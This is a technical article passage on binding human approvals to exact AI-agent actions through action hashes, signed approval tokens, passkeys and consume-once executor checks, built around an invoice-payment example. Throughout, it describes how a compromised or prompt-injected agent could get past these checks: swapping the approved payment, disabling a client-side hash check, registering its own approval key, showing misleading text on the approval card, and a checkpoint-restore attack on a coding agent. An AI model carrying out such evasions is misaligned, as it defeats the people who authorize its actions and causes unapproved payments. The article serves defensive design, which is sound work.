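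Keeping the credential away from the agent isn't enough without the comparison, because a proxy that adds the bank key to any request from the agent would pay 4,800.00 EUR just as it would pay 480.00. An approval tied to the exact payment isn't enough either if the agent has its own copy of the key, because the agent can then pay without presenting an approval. Yu and colleagues used public documentation to rate ten other approaches on both points. Two fully protected the secret against a compromised requester, but none fully bound an authorization to one specific operation. The researchers set the criteria themselves, so the ratings mainly show that existing designs tend to solve one half of the problem.

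The custodian adds little delay. In a test on one machine, a call through it took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 milliseconds for a direct call with a key. The test used a software stand-in for the manager's device and left out the time a person needs to read and decide, which will be far longer.

The security proof assumes that the placement rule holds, meaning the agent can't supply any relevant field after the custodian has accepted the grant. If the custodian looked up supplier-0417 in a table that the agent could edit, the proof would not apply.

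### A precedent in software deployment

Google uses a similar arrangement to control which software may run in its data centres, with employees in the agent's position. An engineer with legitimate access to the deployment system still shouldn't be able to run unreviewed code on user data. *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the check, which Google had already presented publicly as a deploy-time control when it announced the first version of the paper (Google, 2019).

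Google's Borg system runs the company's programs, called jobs, on its clusters. Before deployment, another engineer normally reviews the code, and an isolated build system turns it into a program. The build system signs a certificate that records the sources and the cryptographic hashes of the result, so later changes to the program can be detected. Command-line flags and other configuration also go through review, for the same reason that a manifest includes every argument.

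The check happens when somebody submits the job. Borg's central controller, Borg Prime, consults Binary Authorization before it issues the certificate that the job uses to prove its identity to other services. If the job doesn't meet the policy for that identity, Borg doesn't start it, even if the person who submitted it is otherwise authorized to deploy. The engineer can't skip the check and get the certificate elsewhere, because the component that consults the policy also issues the certificates.

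The comparison with an agent's payment is limited because an executor that compares action hashes checks every operation, while Google checks a program when it starts. The program may then perform millions of operations under its certificate. Google repeats the check at least once a day while the job runs, but if it finds a violation then, it notifies the service's owners rather than stopping the job automatically.

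The design also lets a developer override the check with a flag in an emergency. The system then records the justification and alerts the central security team. A few services are allowed to opt out. By the 1972 standard, the override and everyone who can use it are part of the security mechanism. The paper says that the check reduces insider risk but gives no figures for blocked deployments. It is good evidence that a very large organization can operate such a control, but weaker evidence of how many attacks the control prevents.

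### Permit, defer or deny

Faramesh applies the idea to agents in general. Fatmi calls its checkpoint the Action Authorization Boundary and defines it as a function:

B(A, P, S) → PERMIT, DEFER or DENY

A is the canonical action, P is the current policy, and S is the state of the system, including spending totals and approvals. PERMIT allows the action to run. DENY ends the attempt. DEFER suspends it until something changes, such as when a person's decision arrives.

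When the agent proposes the payment of 480.00 EUR, the policy requires a manager's approval, so the result is DEFER. At 10:00 the manager approves. This changes S rather than releasing the payment directly, and the boundary evaluates the same action again. The approval is one input to that evaluation, so the result is now PERMIT unless another rule forbids the payment, for example because the account has reached its daily limit.

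With a PERMIT, Faramesh issues a signed artifact tied to the action's hash. The executor rejects any call without a matching artifact, so an artifact for hash a41f… can't release an action with hash 9c07…. The artifact also records the policy version, so if the company tightens its policy at 10:03, an artifact from 10:00 no longer works.

In tests on one computer, the boundary took 2.24 milliseconds for a typical decision. Without an artifact, none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded, nor did any of 10,000 calls through a different client. The paper also reports "coverage" of 99.87% when the test included bypass attempts. By its definition, the missing 0.13% would be actions that ran without a valid artifact, which is inconsistent with none of those calls succeeding. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberately injected calls that never received an artifact, so the 0.13% may include attempts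 that the executor refused.

All these results come from an executor built to require artifacts. Fatmi calls the boundary non-bypassable by construction, but the threat model assumes that "execution endpoints obey" its decisions. The paper is also inconsistent about the executor's role. One passage says that executors must reject calls without an artifact for the right hash, while another calls this check an extra layer that isn't needed for correctness. The invoice payment needs the check unless the executor accepts calls only from the boundary. Otherwise, an agent that reaches the executor directly can make the 4,800.00 EUR payment regardless of the boundary's decision.

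Faramesh can run as a library in the agent's runtime, as a separate process on the same machine, as a proxy or as a hosted service. Fatmi says that a decision means the same thing in all four. That is true of the function B, which gives the same answer wherever it runs, but the protection differs. An agent that can rewrite the library can ignore a DENY, and Fatmi acknowledges that the library version "assumes host integrity", meaning that nobody has tampered with the machine.

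### When the client does the checking

AegisAgent is an authorization system for agents, and its source code is public. It is harder to classify because it has components on both sides of the boundary. A software development kit (SDK) sits between the agent's runtime and a gateway. The SDK canonicalizes the action, computes its hash and does not run the tool if the hash differs from the approved one. The gateway evaluates policy, manages approvals and includes a token broker, so agents never hold the tools' raw credentials.

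AegisAgent's developers present the SDK's refusal as the defence against a swapped payment. According to their demonstration of an "approve-then-swap" attack, AegisAgent stops an agent or attacker who changes the action after approval, because the SDK refuses if even one byte has changed. Their design record, *ADR-0005* (2026), also assigns the refusal to the SDK. But AegisAgent's *Security Model* assumes that prompt injection may have compromised the agent's process. The SDK is the client in this design, so a compromised agent may control the comparison.

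Used approvals are handled with the same split. According to AegisAgent's *Threat Model (June 2026 reset)* (2026), the system marks an approval as used before execution, and the SDK stops if that step fails. The agent can't reach a record in the gateway, but the SDK still has to act on that record and stop.

The SDK's comparison protects against a colleague who edits a stored run or a bug that overwrites the amount before the SDK reads it, because neither alters the SDK. It protects against a compromised agent only if a component behind the SDK repeats the comparison.

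AegisAgent could repeat the comparison in its gateway, which includes a tool proxy as well as an approval engine. If the proxy receives the complete payment order, computes its digest, compares it with a41f… and only then uses the bank credential, an agent can't bypass the check by disabling the SDK. The SDK's comparison then serves only as an early warning. But if the gateway accepts an approval's identifier and relies on the SDK to have compared the hashes, a compromised process can present the valid approval for 480.00 EUR and send an order for 4,800.00. The token broker doesn't prevent this, because it keeps the key secret but still lets the agent use it for the wrong payment.

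A company can test its own installation to find out which of these it has. It removes the comparison from the SDK, obtains a real approval for the hash a41f…, and then submits the order whose hash is 9c07… to a test account. If the order goes through, only the SDK was checking the hash.

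## Signed approval tokens

At 10:00 the manager approves a payment on a different device, without the executor's involvement. At 10:07 the executor receives an order to pay the supplier. The agent can attach a note that the manager accepted the hash a41f…, but anyone could write that note.

If one program both collects approvals and makes payments, it can look up the decision in its own records. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built normally works this way. A company that separates the two jobs can have the executor query the approval service before each payment, over an authenticated connection. Every payment then depends on the service being available, and the executor's operator has no evidence of its own if the service's records later change. The approval service can instead issue an approval token, which is an authenticated record that a named approver accepted a given hash,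 under stated limits. The executor checks the token with a key it already has and keeps a copy.

The token can reach the executor by an untrusted route, even through the agent. The agent could delay or lose it, but any change would invalidate the signature. HARP, a proposed protocol for approving the actions of coding agents, assumes that anything relaying messages may delay, reorder, drop or try to alter them, so the program at the execution boundary must verify the signed decision itself.

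### The fields of the payment's token

Some of the most detailed designs are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft is valid for at most six months. The drafts discussed here are individual proposals, not IETF standards.

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) describes a record that the approver signs before an action runs. Most of the fields below come from that draft, but the values are invented for the invoice payment.

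| Field | Value in the token | What the executor compares it with | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| action hash | a41f… | the digest it computes from the order | using the approval for a different payment |
| approval identifier | approval-731 | its record of used approvals | presenting one approval as two |
| approver | manager-12 | the company's list of approvers and their keys | approval by someone without authority |
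| audience | payment-executor | its own name, from its configuration | using the approval at another executor |
| expiry | 10:15 | its own clock | using an old approval after circumstances have changed |
| nonce | 5e9b… | the random value issued for this request | using a signature from another request |
| policy version | c2d8… | the digest of the policy now in force | using an approval given under different rules |

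At 10:07, the executor verifies the signature first, because until then it can't know who wrote the fields. It takes the public key from its own configuration or from a directory it trusts. A public key included in the token doesn't alone prove who signed it, since a forger can sign with their own private key and include the matching public key. The signature must also cover every field. If it covered only the hash, the agent could change the expiry time from 10:15 to 23:59.

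**Action hash.** The executor builds the manifest from the order it is about to send and computes its digest. For 480.00 EUR it gets a41f…, which matches the digest in the token. For 4,800.00 EUR it gets 9c07…, so the token doesn't cover the payment. If the executor accepted a digest supplied with the order, the agent could send the altered order with a41f… and pass the check.

**Approval identifier.** Suppose the company owes the supplier two identical instalments. The two manifests have the same contents and therefore the same hash. The manager approves both, and each approval has its own identifier, so the executor can make both payments and refuse a third. With the hash alone, it couldn't distinguish the second approval from a repeat of the first.

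**Approver.** The person named has to be allowed to approve this payment, and the signing key has to belong to that person. Schrock also forbids the initiator of an action from approving it, so a valid signature from the invoice agent's own key wouldn't count. The executor or the company's policy has to determine who can approve, because if the agent could supply the list, it could choose a manager who approves everything.

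The **audience** field matters most when several executors accept approvals from the same managers. Suppose a company has one payment executor in Berlin and another in Madrid, each with its own record of used approvals. Without an audience, an agent could present the same token once to each executor, and both records would show a first use. The field is easy to overlook. The tenth revision of Schrock's draft mentioned an audience in its abstract but left it out of the example record, and the next revision added it.

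**Expiry.** The payment runs eight minutes before the token expires. HARP allows a small, bounded difference between clocks so that a token doesn't fail just because the executor's clock is a few seconds fast. The right lifetime depends on the action. Fifteen minutes is enough for a payment that is ready to send, but not for one waiting for an overnight batch.

A nonce is a random value intended for one use. The approval service issues it when the agent asks for approval, and the approver's signature covers it. Nobody can predict the nonce, so the signature can't be obtained in advance. Schrock requires at least 128 random bits.

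**Policy version.** Schrock uses both the policy's name and a digest of its contents. If an administrator edits the policy without changing its label, "version 12", the name still matches but the digest doesn't. A drawback is that correcting a spelling mistake in the policy also voids every outstanding approval. Wu and colleagues accept this drawback, and their profile requires a new decision even if the new policy allows nothing that the old one forbade.

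HARP and Schrock also include signed refusals, so an auditor can later confirm that a manager said no. The executor then has to check the decision as well as the hash. A refusal of a41f… contains the correct hash and a valid signature, so a program that checks only those two could accept it as an approval.

When a payment needs two approvals, the agent could also combine signatures from separate requests. Suppose one manager signs a large payment at 10:00 and then withdraws the request. At 10:05 the agent requests the same payment again, and a second manager signs it. Both signatures are genuine and unexpired and cover the same hash, so the agent could present them as a pair. To prevent this, Schrock adds a random value that all signatures for one attempt must share. A component the executor trusts must issue that value, because if the agent chose it, the agent could use the same one for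 both requests.

### Two fields that European law already requires

European payment law contains an older and narrower version of this token. When a payer authorizes a remote electronic payment with "strong customer authentication", two or more independent elements, such as a password and a phone, produce an authentication code. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires "dynamic linking" between that code and the payment. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and changing either one invalidates the code. The provider must also make sure that the code it accepts corresponds to the amount and payee the payer originally agreed to.

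The provider may accept the code only once. It must be impossible to forge the code or work out a new one from earlier codes. The regulation also requires providers to protect the information shown to the payer throughout the process.

The code covers fewer fields than the action hash, and the difference is larger for batches. When a payer approves several payments together, the regulation requires a code specific to the total and the payees. If a batch pays one supplier 480 EUR and another 120 EUR, swapping the two amounts leaves the total and the payees unchanged, so the wording doesn't require the code to change. The swap would change the digest of a manifest that lists each payment separately.

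The company in the example may not need such a code. The regulation lets providers skip strong customer authentication for businesses that use dedicated corporate payment processes, if the authorities are satisfied that these are at least as secure. Providers can also skip it for payees on a list of trusted beneficiaries. Dynamic linking is a useful precedent for binding an approval to its contents, but a company can't assume that its bank will perform the check.

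The rules don't require a particular technology. Recital 4, as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), mentions one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic methods. The European Banking Authority (EBA) adds that the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code, so a provider can meet the rules by computing it on its own servers. What an approval token proves, however, depends on where it is signed.

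### Who signs the approval

The same seven fields can carry a signature from the manager's own device, a signature from the approval service, or a MAC made with a key that the service and the executor share.

| What authenticates the token | What a valid check shows | Who can verify it | Who could produce a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| a passkey on the manager's phone | the key registered to the manager signed these fields | anyone with the manager's public key | someone who can unlock the passkey, or who can register a key in the manager's name |
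| the approval service's private key | the service recorded the manager's approval | anyone with the service's public key | anyone who controls the service's key |
| a key shared by the service and the executor | someone with that key made the tag | only someone with that key | anyone with that key, including the executor |

A passkey gives the most direct evidence of the manager's approval. Under the WebAuthn standard, which defines how websites use passkeys, the site sends the device a value called a challenge, and the device signs it. In an ordinary login, the challenge is a random number. In Schrock's strongest arrangement, it is the hash of the whole approval record, and the manager has to unlock the key with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The approval service prepares the record and passes on the result, but it can't produce the manager's signature.

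When the service signs instead, the token contains the manager's name but no proof from the manager. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) makes this limitation explicit. It defines signed records of agents' actions, in a format called NOA, that an operator can register in a public log. If a record includes an approver's name, the signature shows that the issuer wrote the name and that nobody has altered it since, but a record naming someone who never held a key would pass the same checks.

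Toraman's *The NOA Action Digest* (2026), a companion draft, applies the point to a gate, the component that issues the authorization record. The gate signs with its own key, so its signature doesn't show that the named person held any key, or who physically approved the action. For the invoice payment, such a token proves that the approval service recorded "manager-12 approved a41f…". Someone who breaks into the service can make it sign the same statement about 9c07….

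A company can strengthen the evidence by keeping the manager's signature with the service's record. A verifier can then check that a key registered to an approver signed a decision about this exact action. Toraman also warns that when two signatures are supposed to come from different parties, the verifier has to compare the keys themselves and not only their names, because an attacker could register one key under two names.

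Checking a signature from the manager's device still depends on the list that connects keys to people, which Schrock's draft calls the Approver Directory. If the approval service alone controls this list, the service can register its own key under the manager's name and sign with it. Schrock writes that this arrangement relocates the forgery instead of preventing it. The draft therefore requires the organization to sign the directory with its own key. If the service's operator runs the directory, someone else must also approve each new entry.

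If only the operator vouches for the directory, a verifier is supposed to treat signatures merely as statements by the operator. Schrock acknowledges that the reference software doesn't yet do this. The formal models of the protocol's state machine don't cover the directory either. The defence is sensible, but a company that adopts the draft will have to build and test this defence itself.

A MAC is weaker evidence than a signature but may be enough inside one system. If the same operator runs the approval service and the executor, and the agent can't reach their key, a valid tag shows the executor that the fields are genuine. It can't prove to an auditor that the approval service created the tag, because the executor could have done so itself. Sharing one key among several executors is a more immediate risk, because a fault in any of them could let an attacker forge approvals for the others.

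Signatures from the approval service are a reasonable minimum when the service and the executor are separate. Passkey signatures are worth the extra work when the company might have to prove an approval to an outsider, or when it doesn't want to rely entirely on the service. They don't remove the need to protect keys. Toraman's reference software keeps the key that signs execution grants in the process those grants are supposed to protect, and the draft doesn't claim that the software provides unforgeable authority.

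### How the gateway combines both

The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built uses a passkey for the approval and can issue a separate token for execution. When the manager opens the approval page, the gateway computes this challenge for the phone to sign:

c = H(JCS({tag, digest, approval_id, nonce, grant_digest}))

H is SHA-256, and JCS is the canonical form that RFC 8785 defines. The tag limits the signature to one purpose, as the label does in the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol. The digest is a41f…, the identifier names this approval, and the nonce makes the challenge fresh. The last field is empty unless the manager also ticks "allow similar".

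The phone doesn't sign c alone. It signs data about the passkey operation together with a hash of the browser's data, which contains c and the address of the page that requested the signature. The gateway then checks four things:

1. The signature verifies with the manager's registered public key.
2. The request came from the gateway's own approval page.
3. The signature was made for the gateway and not for another service.
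4. The manager unlocked the passkey.

The gateway must also check that the signed challenge matches this payment, since an altered payment would have a different c.

Canonical JSON labels each value and marks where it begins and ends, so different pairs of identifier and nonce produce different bytes. If a program instead joined the two values directly, identifier 12 with nonce 345 and identifier 123 with nonce 45 would both give 12345, and one signature would be valid for both approvals.

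When the manager ticks "allow similar", this creates a standing grant that covers later actions with different hashes. The gateway writes the grant's limits, and the manager signs a digest of them. Only the amount and the free text may vary, the amount up to a cap and the text up to a maximum length. The payee must stay the same, and the grant has an expiry, a maximum number of uses and a limit on the total amount. The gateway has to check each field of a payment under the grant against the signed limits, because there is no single approved hash to compare it with.

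This convenience can magnify a mistake. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a careless approver who accepts 30% of requests without reading them. An attack that tried to send a message to a new recipient succeeded 30% of the time without grants, but 70% of the time when the approver could grant similar actions in advance, because one careless click covered later uses. For another simulated approver, who read the main fields but sometimes missed a changed recipient, grants reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero. The researchers chose these error rates, so the results illustrate the trade-off but don't measure how people behave.

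After verifying the passkey signature, the gateway can carry out the stored action itself. If a separate program has to do so, the gateway issues a short-lived token over four values:

{h, aud, exp, jti}

Each approval token contains the action hash, the audience, the expiry and a unique token identifier. The gateway signs these fields with Ed25519, a widely used digital signature algorithm. In the invoice example, it could issue a token at 10:07 for a41f…, addressed to the payment executor and valid for one minute. The executor verifies the signature with the gateway's public key, checks that the hash matches its order, checks the audience and the time, and makes sure it hasn't accepted that identifier before.

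This token leaves out the approver and the policy version because the gateway has already checked them. That keeps the executor simple, but the executor has to trust the gateway on both points. Someone who steals the gateway's signing key can authorize a payment that no manager has seen. The stored passkey signature would later reveal that the approval was missing, but the executor doesn't check it before paying. To protect against a compromised gateway, a company has to send the passkey signature to the executor as well and have the executor verify it.

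In tests on a laptop, the gateway verified a passkey approval in a median of 3.4 milliseconds, and checking a stored receipt offline took a median of 0.144 milliseconds. These times exclude network delays and the time a person needs to decide whether to approve.

### What the formal proofs cover

Kodathala and colleagues wrote 53 lemmas (precise statements about the protocol) for the Tamarin prover, covering the gateway and several weaker designs. All 53 had the expected result, including those the researchers expected to fail because they had removed a protection.

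For the gateway, the main results hold for any number of sessions. Tamarin also proved that each approval identifier allows at most one execution and that an outsider with only the approver's public key can verify which action the device signed. Some of the results depend on the three assumptions already mentioned, and dropping each one weakens the guarantees in a different way.

**The person decides from the trusted part of the card.** If this assumption fails, an agent can get approval for a payment of 500 to an attacker by describing it as "send 5 to alice". The signature still covers the real payment, so the record is accurate even though the person was deceived.

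**Only the owner of the device can register its first key.** Without this assumption, an agent can find a user who has no passkey yet, register its own under that user's name and approve its own actions. Dropping this assumption does the most damage, as Tamarin then falsified four lemmas, including the one that lets an outsider rely on the signature. The proof and Schrock's directory thus both depend on control over whose key is registered under whose name.

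Signed approval tokens rely on the approval page showing the action whose challenge it sends to the device. A passkey device doesn't display the challenge, so the page could otherwise show one payment and obtain a signature for another. An outsider could still verify what the device signed, but not that the person agreed to it.

The limit of one execution per approval needs none of these assumptions, because the gateway's own records enforce it.

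Tamarin's results for the weaker designs show which protection each lacks. "Not stated" means the researchers gave no such lemma for that design.

| Design | Only the approved action runs | The approver's key covers that action | At most one execution | "Approved" means a person approved that action | An outsider can verify the approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full gateway | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
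| passkey approves the run, not the action | no | no | yes | yes | not stated |
| agent writes the text on the card | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| gateway doesn't mark approvals as used | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| one-time code relayed through the agent's chat | no | not stated | yes | no | not stated |
| "yes" in the agent's chat | no | not stated | yes | no | not stated |
| shared-key MAC in place of the passkey | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

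The passkey signature that approves a whole run is as hard to forge as the one in the full gateway, but an agent can use the approval for a different action because the signature covers the run rather than a specific action. The MAC still stops the agent from substituting a payment, provided the agent doesn't have the key. With the key kept from the agent, the MAC fails only when an outside party has to verify the approval.

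Schrock reports a similar pattern from a separate Tamarin model of the receipt protocol. Ten required properties hold. When the model omits the step that marks an approval as used, the same receipt can be used twice. When it omits the check against an exact version of the authority registry, the protocol accepts an outdated version.

The gateway model leaves out expiry, and the nonce is unnecessary in it because each approval already has a fresh identifier. Its proofs don't cover free text that a grant allows to vary. The main lemmas are about actions that the gateway releases, and none includes the Ed25519 token, so a company that uses the token has to establish for itself that its executor checks all four values correctly.

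### Evidence of a decision and authority to act

The manager's passkey signature and the gateway's short-lived token both refer to a41f…, but the signature is evidence that a decision took place, while the token authorizes the executor to make one payment. Schrock writes in the draft's abstract, "A receipt is evidence, not authorization."

The difference matters when someone reuses an old record. Suppose the company archives the manager's signed approval for its auditors, and an attacker copies the archive. The signature should still verify years later so that auditors can check it. Schrock notes that a receipt checked offline remains valid even if the company revoked the approver's key an hour after the action. An executor that treated every genuine receipt as permission could therefore pay the invoice again if the attacker submitted the archived copy.

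Wu and colleagues build the separation into their execution-boundary profile. After evaluating a proposed action, a system creates an Execution Release Contract, a kind of certificate that records the decision and the conditions for acting on it. It contains the policy versions, the time of the decision, a validity period, and digests of the exact action and the evidence considered. The system has to issue a separate Execution Grant before anyone is permitted to act.

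For the invoice payment, the sequence could be as follows.

1. The manager approves a41f…, and the manager's phone signs the approval.
2. The approval service evaluates the company's policies, with the manager's approval as part of the evidence, and creates a contract that records ALLOW.
3. The service issues a grant for this one payment, with the status ISSUED.
4. At 10:07 the executor presents the grant and the order for a final check, which Wu and colleagues call redemption.

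Redemption succeeds only if all of these conditions hold:

- The contract is genuine and records ALLOW.
- The grant belongs to that contract and still has the status ISSUED.
- The digest of the order matches the one in the contract.
- The grant allows no more than the contract does.
- The current time is within the validity period.
- The policies, evidence and other conditions are still as the contract requires.

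If the company's security team revokes the grant at 10:05, the payment stops, but the contract remains a true record of the earlier decision. An auditor can receive a copy of the contract without gaining the power to pay anyone.

The last condition can be stricter than a company wants. The basic profile requires the context at redemption to be identical to the recorded context. If that context includes the day's spending total, any other payment between the decision and 10:07 changes it, and the executor has to refuse. The designers could record only whether the payment stays below the daily limit, which changes less often. They would then have to make sure the simplified context still contains everything the decision depends on.

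A small system may not need two separate files. Wu and colleagues allow a deployment to put the contract, or a reference to it, inside the credential that grants authority. The program's logic must still keep the two roles distinct, so that holding a valid record never replaces checking that the authority is current.

Separating the approval from the grant also creates a new risk that one approval could lead to several grants. If the agent submits the manager's approval twice, a service that doesn't check for repeats might issue two grants with different identifiers, and the executor would accept both as unused. Schrock requires the service to tie each approval to a single grant. If the request arrives again, the service may return the same grant but must not create a second usable one.

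Even then, a nonce in the contract doesn't limit the grant to one payment. Wu and colleagues point out that a nonce only distinguishes one contract or grant from another. A second payment fails only if the first changed the grant's status from ISSUED to CONSUMED.

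## What the executor does just before the action runs

Changing that status is one of nine steps the executor takes at 10:07. Several of them protect the payment only if they run in the right order.

```
pay(order_id, token):
    order    = private copy of the pending order            # 1 load
    action   = resolve(order)                               # 2 defaults, paths, addresses
    bytes    = canonicalize(action)                         # 3
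    digest   = SHA-256(bytes)                               # 4

    approval = fields of the token, if its signature verifies
    refuse unless digest == approval.action_hash            # 5 compare
    refuse unless now < approval.expiry                     # 6 expiry and scope
              and approval.audience == "payment-executor"
              and approval.policy == digest of current policy

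    refuse unless consume(approval.id)                      # 7 works once per approval
    result = bank.pay(action, key = approval.id)            # 8 execute
    record(approval.id, digest, result)                     # 9
```

The executor works on a private copy so nobody can edit the order between steps. The key in step 8 lets the bank recognize a repeated request if the first reply gets lost.

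UT Austin's slides add a check of the facts that the approver relied on. For example, before an agent publishes a quiz, the program confirms that no student has attempted it and that the recipients are still the same. For the payment, the executor would confirm that nobody has paid invoice INV-2291 since the approval. This check belongs with step 6, before the executor uses up the approval.

Here is what can happen to the payment if a developer puts neighbouring steps in the wrong order.

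| Wrong order | What happens to the payment |
|---|---|
| canonicalize and hash, then resolve | The order names no debit account, and its digest matches an approval of the same incomplete order. The executor then fills in the default account, which somebody has changed to the payroll account. |
| consume, then check | An order for 4,800.00 EUR arrives with the manager's token. The executor uses up the approval, finds the mismatch and refuses. When the correct order for 480.00 arrives, it has no approval left. |
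| execute, then consume | The bank pays 480.00. The executor crashes before it marks the approval as used, restarts, and pays again. |
| record the result, then execute | The executor records the payment as made, but the bank rejects it. Nobody looks for the missing money until the supplier complains. |

Consuming the approval too early costs the manager another click, whereas consuming it too late can cost the company 480 EUR.

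### Filling in what the order leaves out

An order rarely contains everything that determines its effect, and the debit account in the table is a simple example. The executor has to fill in the missing parts before it computes the digest, and the approval service must do the same before the manager reads the manifest. Otherwise the two digests would differ even for an unchanged payment.

Kodathala and colleagues' gateway has a rule for each type of argument. It makes file paths absolute, puts email addresses in lower case and splits shell commands into lists of separate arguments. It refuses any argument that isn't in the tool's definition. It also allows only one amount per call. Otherwise, an agent could hide a payment of 10,000 by adding a second field of −10,000, because a program that sums the two would get zero.

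When the executor runs on the gateway's own machine, the gateway also follows symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. In one scripted attack, the agent swapped one of these links after the approval. The attack worked in every trial where the approval covered only the session, and in no trial where the approval covered the exact action.

Some of the missing information may be in a remote service, where the executor can't see it by reading the order. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this in *Safe to Resume?* to attack Cline, a coding agent that can restore an earlier state of its task. The user had authorized a mail-forwarding rule for a disposable test mailbox, but the mail service applied each new rule to whichever mailbox was active in the session.

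1. Cline saved a checkpoint with the rule still pending, then created the rule on the test mailbox.
2. The task switched the active mailbox to the user's real one for a read-only check.
3. A malicious tool server caused an error, and the user restored the checkpoint.
4. Cline created the pending rule again, and the service installed it on the real mailbox.

The experiment didn't involve approval hashes, but a digest of the pending request's arguments would have matched because the request had not changed. The manifest needs a field for the mailbox. The executor must also name the mailbox in its request to the service, because the active mailbox could change again after the executor looks it up.

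### Hashing the order that will run

If the executor accepts a digest from the agent, it compares the token's a41f… with whatever the agent wrote and never checks the order itself. Having the executor compute the digest fixes this only if it hashes the same object it runs. Suppose the agent submits a manifest for 480.00 EUR and a separate bank order for 4,800.00 EUR. The executor hashes the manifest, gets a41f…, finds that it matches the token and sends the bank order, which it never hashed.

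In the pseudocode, the executor hashes `action` and passes the same variable to the bank call. A reviewer can check this by tracing the variable between the two lines. If the code reads a value from the agent's original message after step 4, such as a delivery date, the digest doesn't cover that value.

Das (2026), in *Execution Finality for Agentic AI*, an individual Internet-Draft, takes this further. The draft treats every proposed action as ineffective until it passes a component called the Finality Sink, located at the execution boundary. The sink doesn't rely on a description from an earlier program. It reconstructs one from the operation in front of it, including the tool, the parameters, the destination and the recipient or account. It then compares the result with three things:

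- the evidence that separate components recorded when they first received the action and when they validated it
- an execution handle, which names the operation and the sink and isn't enough on its own
- the sink's own records, such as counters and policy versions, which can only move forward

If everything agrees, the sink advances its records and lets the operation proceed. If it can't reconstruct a required field, it refuses.

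For the invoice, such a sink would read the amount and the account from the finished message to the bank. This could catch a bug in the code that translates orders into the bank's format, such as one that moves a decimal point. An executor that hashes the order before translation would miss that bug. The company would have to write a second translation, from the bank's format back to the manifest's fields, and keep it separate from the first so that the two don't share a mistake.

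The draft describes an architecture with example data formats and leaves measuring the delay to implementers. For fast systems, it suggests reusing digests that another component computed when the action was first proposed. If the sink used such a digest instead of reconstructing the action itself, it would again be relying on an earlier program. Reusing the digest of the approved action is harmless, but the sink has to compute the pending action's digest itself.

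### The stored action or a resubmitted one

The executor can get the order in step 1 from the approval service or from the agent. The approval service may have stored the action when the agent proposed it, so that the agent later sends only an identifier. Alternatively, the agent may submit the complete action again after the approval, and the executor compares its hash with the approved one.

If the executor runs a stored action, the agent can't substitute a different one after the approval, and the model doesn't have to write the approved payment the same way twice. But the storage needs protection against changes, as the runtime audit showed for Google's agent toolkit. The executor should therefore recompute the stored action's digest too, even if the agent has no access to the storage.

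Resubmission suits an executor that shares no database with the approval service. The executor receives an action and a token, and needs to store only a list of used approvals. However, language models don't reliably produce the same output twice. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that rounding on graphics processors can change a model's output even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. If the model writes a new reference number for the same payment, the digest changes and the executor refuses the payment. Ordinary code in the runtime should keep the approved action and resubmit it, without asking the model to write it again.

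Kodathala and colleagues' gateway runs the stored action but also checks a resubmitted one:

1. The agent sends a tool call. The gateway resolves and hashes it, stores it as pending, and returns an identifier that gives no information about the approval page.
2. The manager approves on a phone.
3. The agent retries with the identifier. In one indivisible step, the gateway changes the approval's status from approved to consumed, and it then executes its stored copy.
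4. If the retry includes arguments with a different digest, the gateway returns the error `effect_mismatch` and runs nothing.

The gateway returns an error instead of ignoring the different arguments and running the stored payment of 480.00 EUR. If it ran the stored payment, an agent that asked for 4,800.00 EUR would receive a success message and might continue as if it had paid the larger amount. The error also gives the operator a reason to investigate.

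In 300 runs on a laptop, the gateway took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to complete the first step, answering a call that needed approval. Policy evaluation, measured separately, took about 0.036 milliseconds. These figures exclude network delays and the time the manager takes to decide, so the gateway is unlikely to be what slows a payment down.

### Comparing digests or whole actions

An executor that has both the full approved action and the full action about to run can compare them directly, without a hash. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy system for agents with two versions, one that compares the actions directly and one that compares hashes. The deployed version makes its decisions in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The other version is written in Python and is used as a reference for testing.

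In both, a permit describes the approved call by its operation, its arguments with their types, and an identifier for each stored value the call uses. Let *s* be this description, *s′* the corresponding description of the call about to run, and D the digest function.

Lean tests whether s = s′

Python tests whether D(s) = D(s′)

Equal descriptions always have equal digests, but two different descriptions could also share a digest. Every hash function gives some different inputs the same digest, because there are more possible inputs than digests of a fixed length. For the Python version, any proof that the executed call equals the approved one must therefore assume that no two different descriptions share a digest, a property called collision freedom. The Lean version compares the descriptions directly, so its proof doesn't need this assumption.

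With SHA-256, the assumption adds little practical risk. Comparing whole actions instead would require the executor to have the complete approved action, which a token containing only the hash a41f… doesn't provide. With either method, the proof assumes that the Python code around the Lean core calls the tool with exactly the arguments that Lean checked.

Agenra's value identifiers make it stricter than an approval hash over the contents. If the agent produces the same summary twice, the second copy gets a new identifier, and an approval to email the first copy doesn't cover it. This prevents text from an unapproved source from passing as the reviewed text, but it also requires another approval for an email that would look identical to the recipient.

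### Two executors and one approval

Suppose the company runs two copies of the executor so that payments continue if one fails. The agent sends the same order and token to both at 10:07. Both copies see that the approval is unused before either marks it as used, so both pay. Every check succeeds, but the supplier receives 960 EUR, twice the approved amount.

The mistake is to read the status and change it in two separate operations. A database can do both in one:

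```
UPDATE approvals
SET    status = 'CONSUMED'
WHERE  id = 'approval-731' AND status = 'APPROVED';
```

The database handles competing updates to the same row one at a time. It reports one changed row to the first executor and none to the second, and only the first may pay. An executor that doesn't store a list of approvals in advance can insert the identifier into a table that forbids duplicates, so that the second insertion fails. If an executor has to wait for the database, it should check the time again afterwards, because the wait may have lasted past 10:15.

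Both executors must use the same record. If the database has copies in two cities, each copy could accept the same approval as unused before it receives the other's update. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, therefore requires the copies to be linearizable, meaning that together they behave like a single database that is always up to date. During a network failure, a copy that loses contact with the others can't check which approvals they have consumed, so it has to stop releasing payments.

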